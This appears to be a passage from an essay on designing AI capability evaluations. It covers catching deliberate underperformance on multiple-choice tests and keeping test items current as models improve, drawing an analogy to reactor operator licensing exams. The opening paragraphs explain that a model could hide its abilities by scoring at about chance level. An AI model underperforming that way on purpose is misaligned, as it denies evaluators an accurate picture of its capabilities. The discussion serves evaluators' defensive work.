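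Multiple-choice questions can catch crude attempts to underperform on purpose. Guessing on 100 questions with four options each gives about 25 correct answers. A model that gets only ten right can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them, since guessing would produce a score that low less than once in 1,000 tests. But a model could underperform more carefully by getting about 25 right, which would look the same as guessing.

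No sampling plan solves this problem, so evaluators need other evidence, such as how the model behaves when it doesn't appear to recognise the test, or how it performs after further training on the task. Testing the same skill in a short question, a practical task and a scenario may also reveal inconsistencies, although some differences between formats have innocent explanations. Without such evidence, failure on a well-designed exam can't establish that a model lacks the ability.

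### Tests that age within months

Reactors change slowly. In April 2025, the NRC's web page for *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors (NUREG-1021)* still listed the 2021 revision as the newest. Companies that write their own simulator outlines normally submit them about 150 days before the exam. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would more than double between submission and the exam.

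The items and their difficulty would then be out of date, but the rest of the plan might not be. Attackers still have to get into a network and avoid detection, even when a new model makes both much easier. Evaluators can therefore keep the catalogue and quotas between ordinary releases while drawing new topics and replacing the items. They should change the quotas only when the threat model changes.

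Automating the routine parts also gives experts more time to write items and build scenarios, since software can draw the topics and check the quotas in seconds. The rejection record becomes more useful with each round. If writers have rejected a topic three times because nobody can build a safe test for it, the topic needs a research project, since a fourth draw is unlikely to help.
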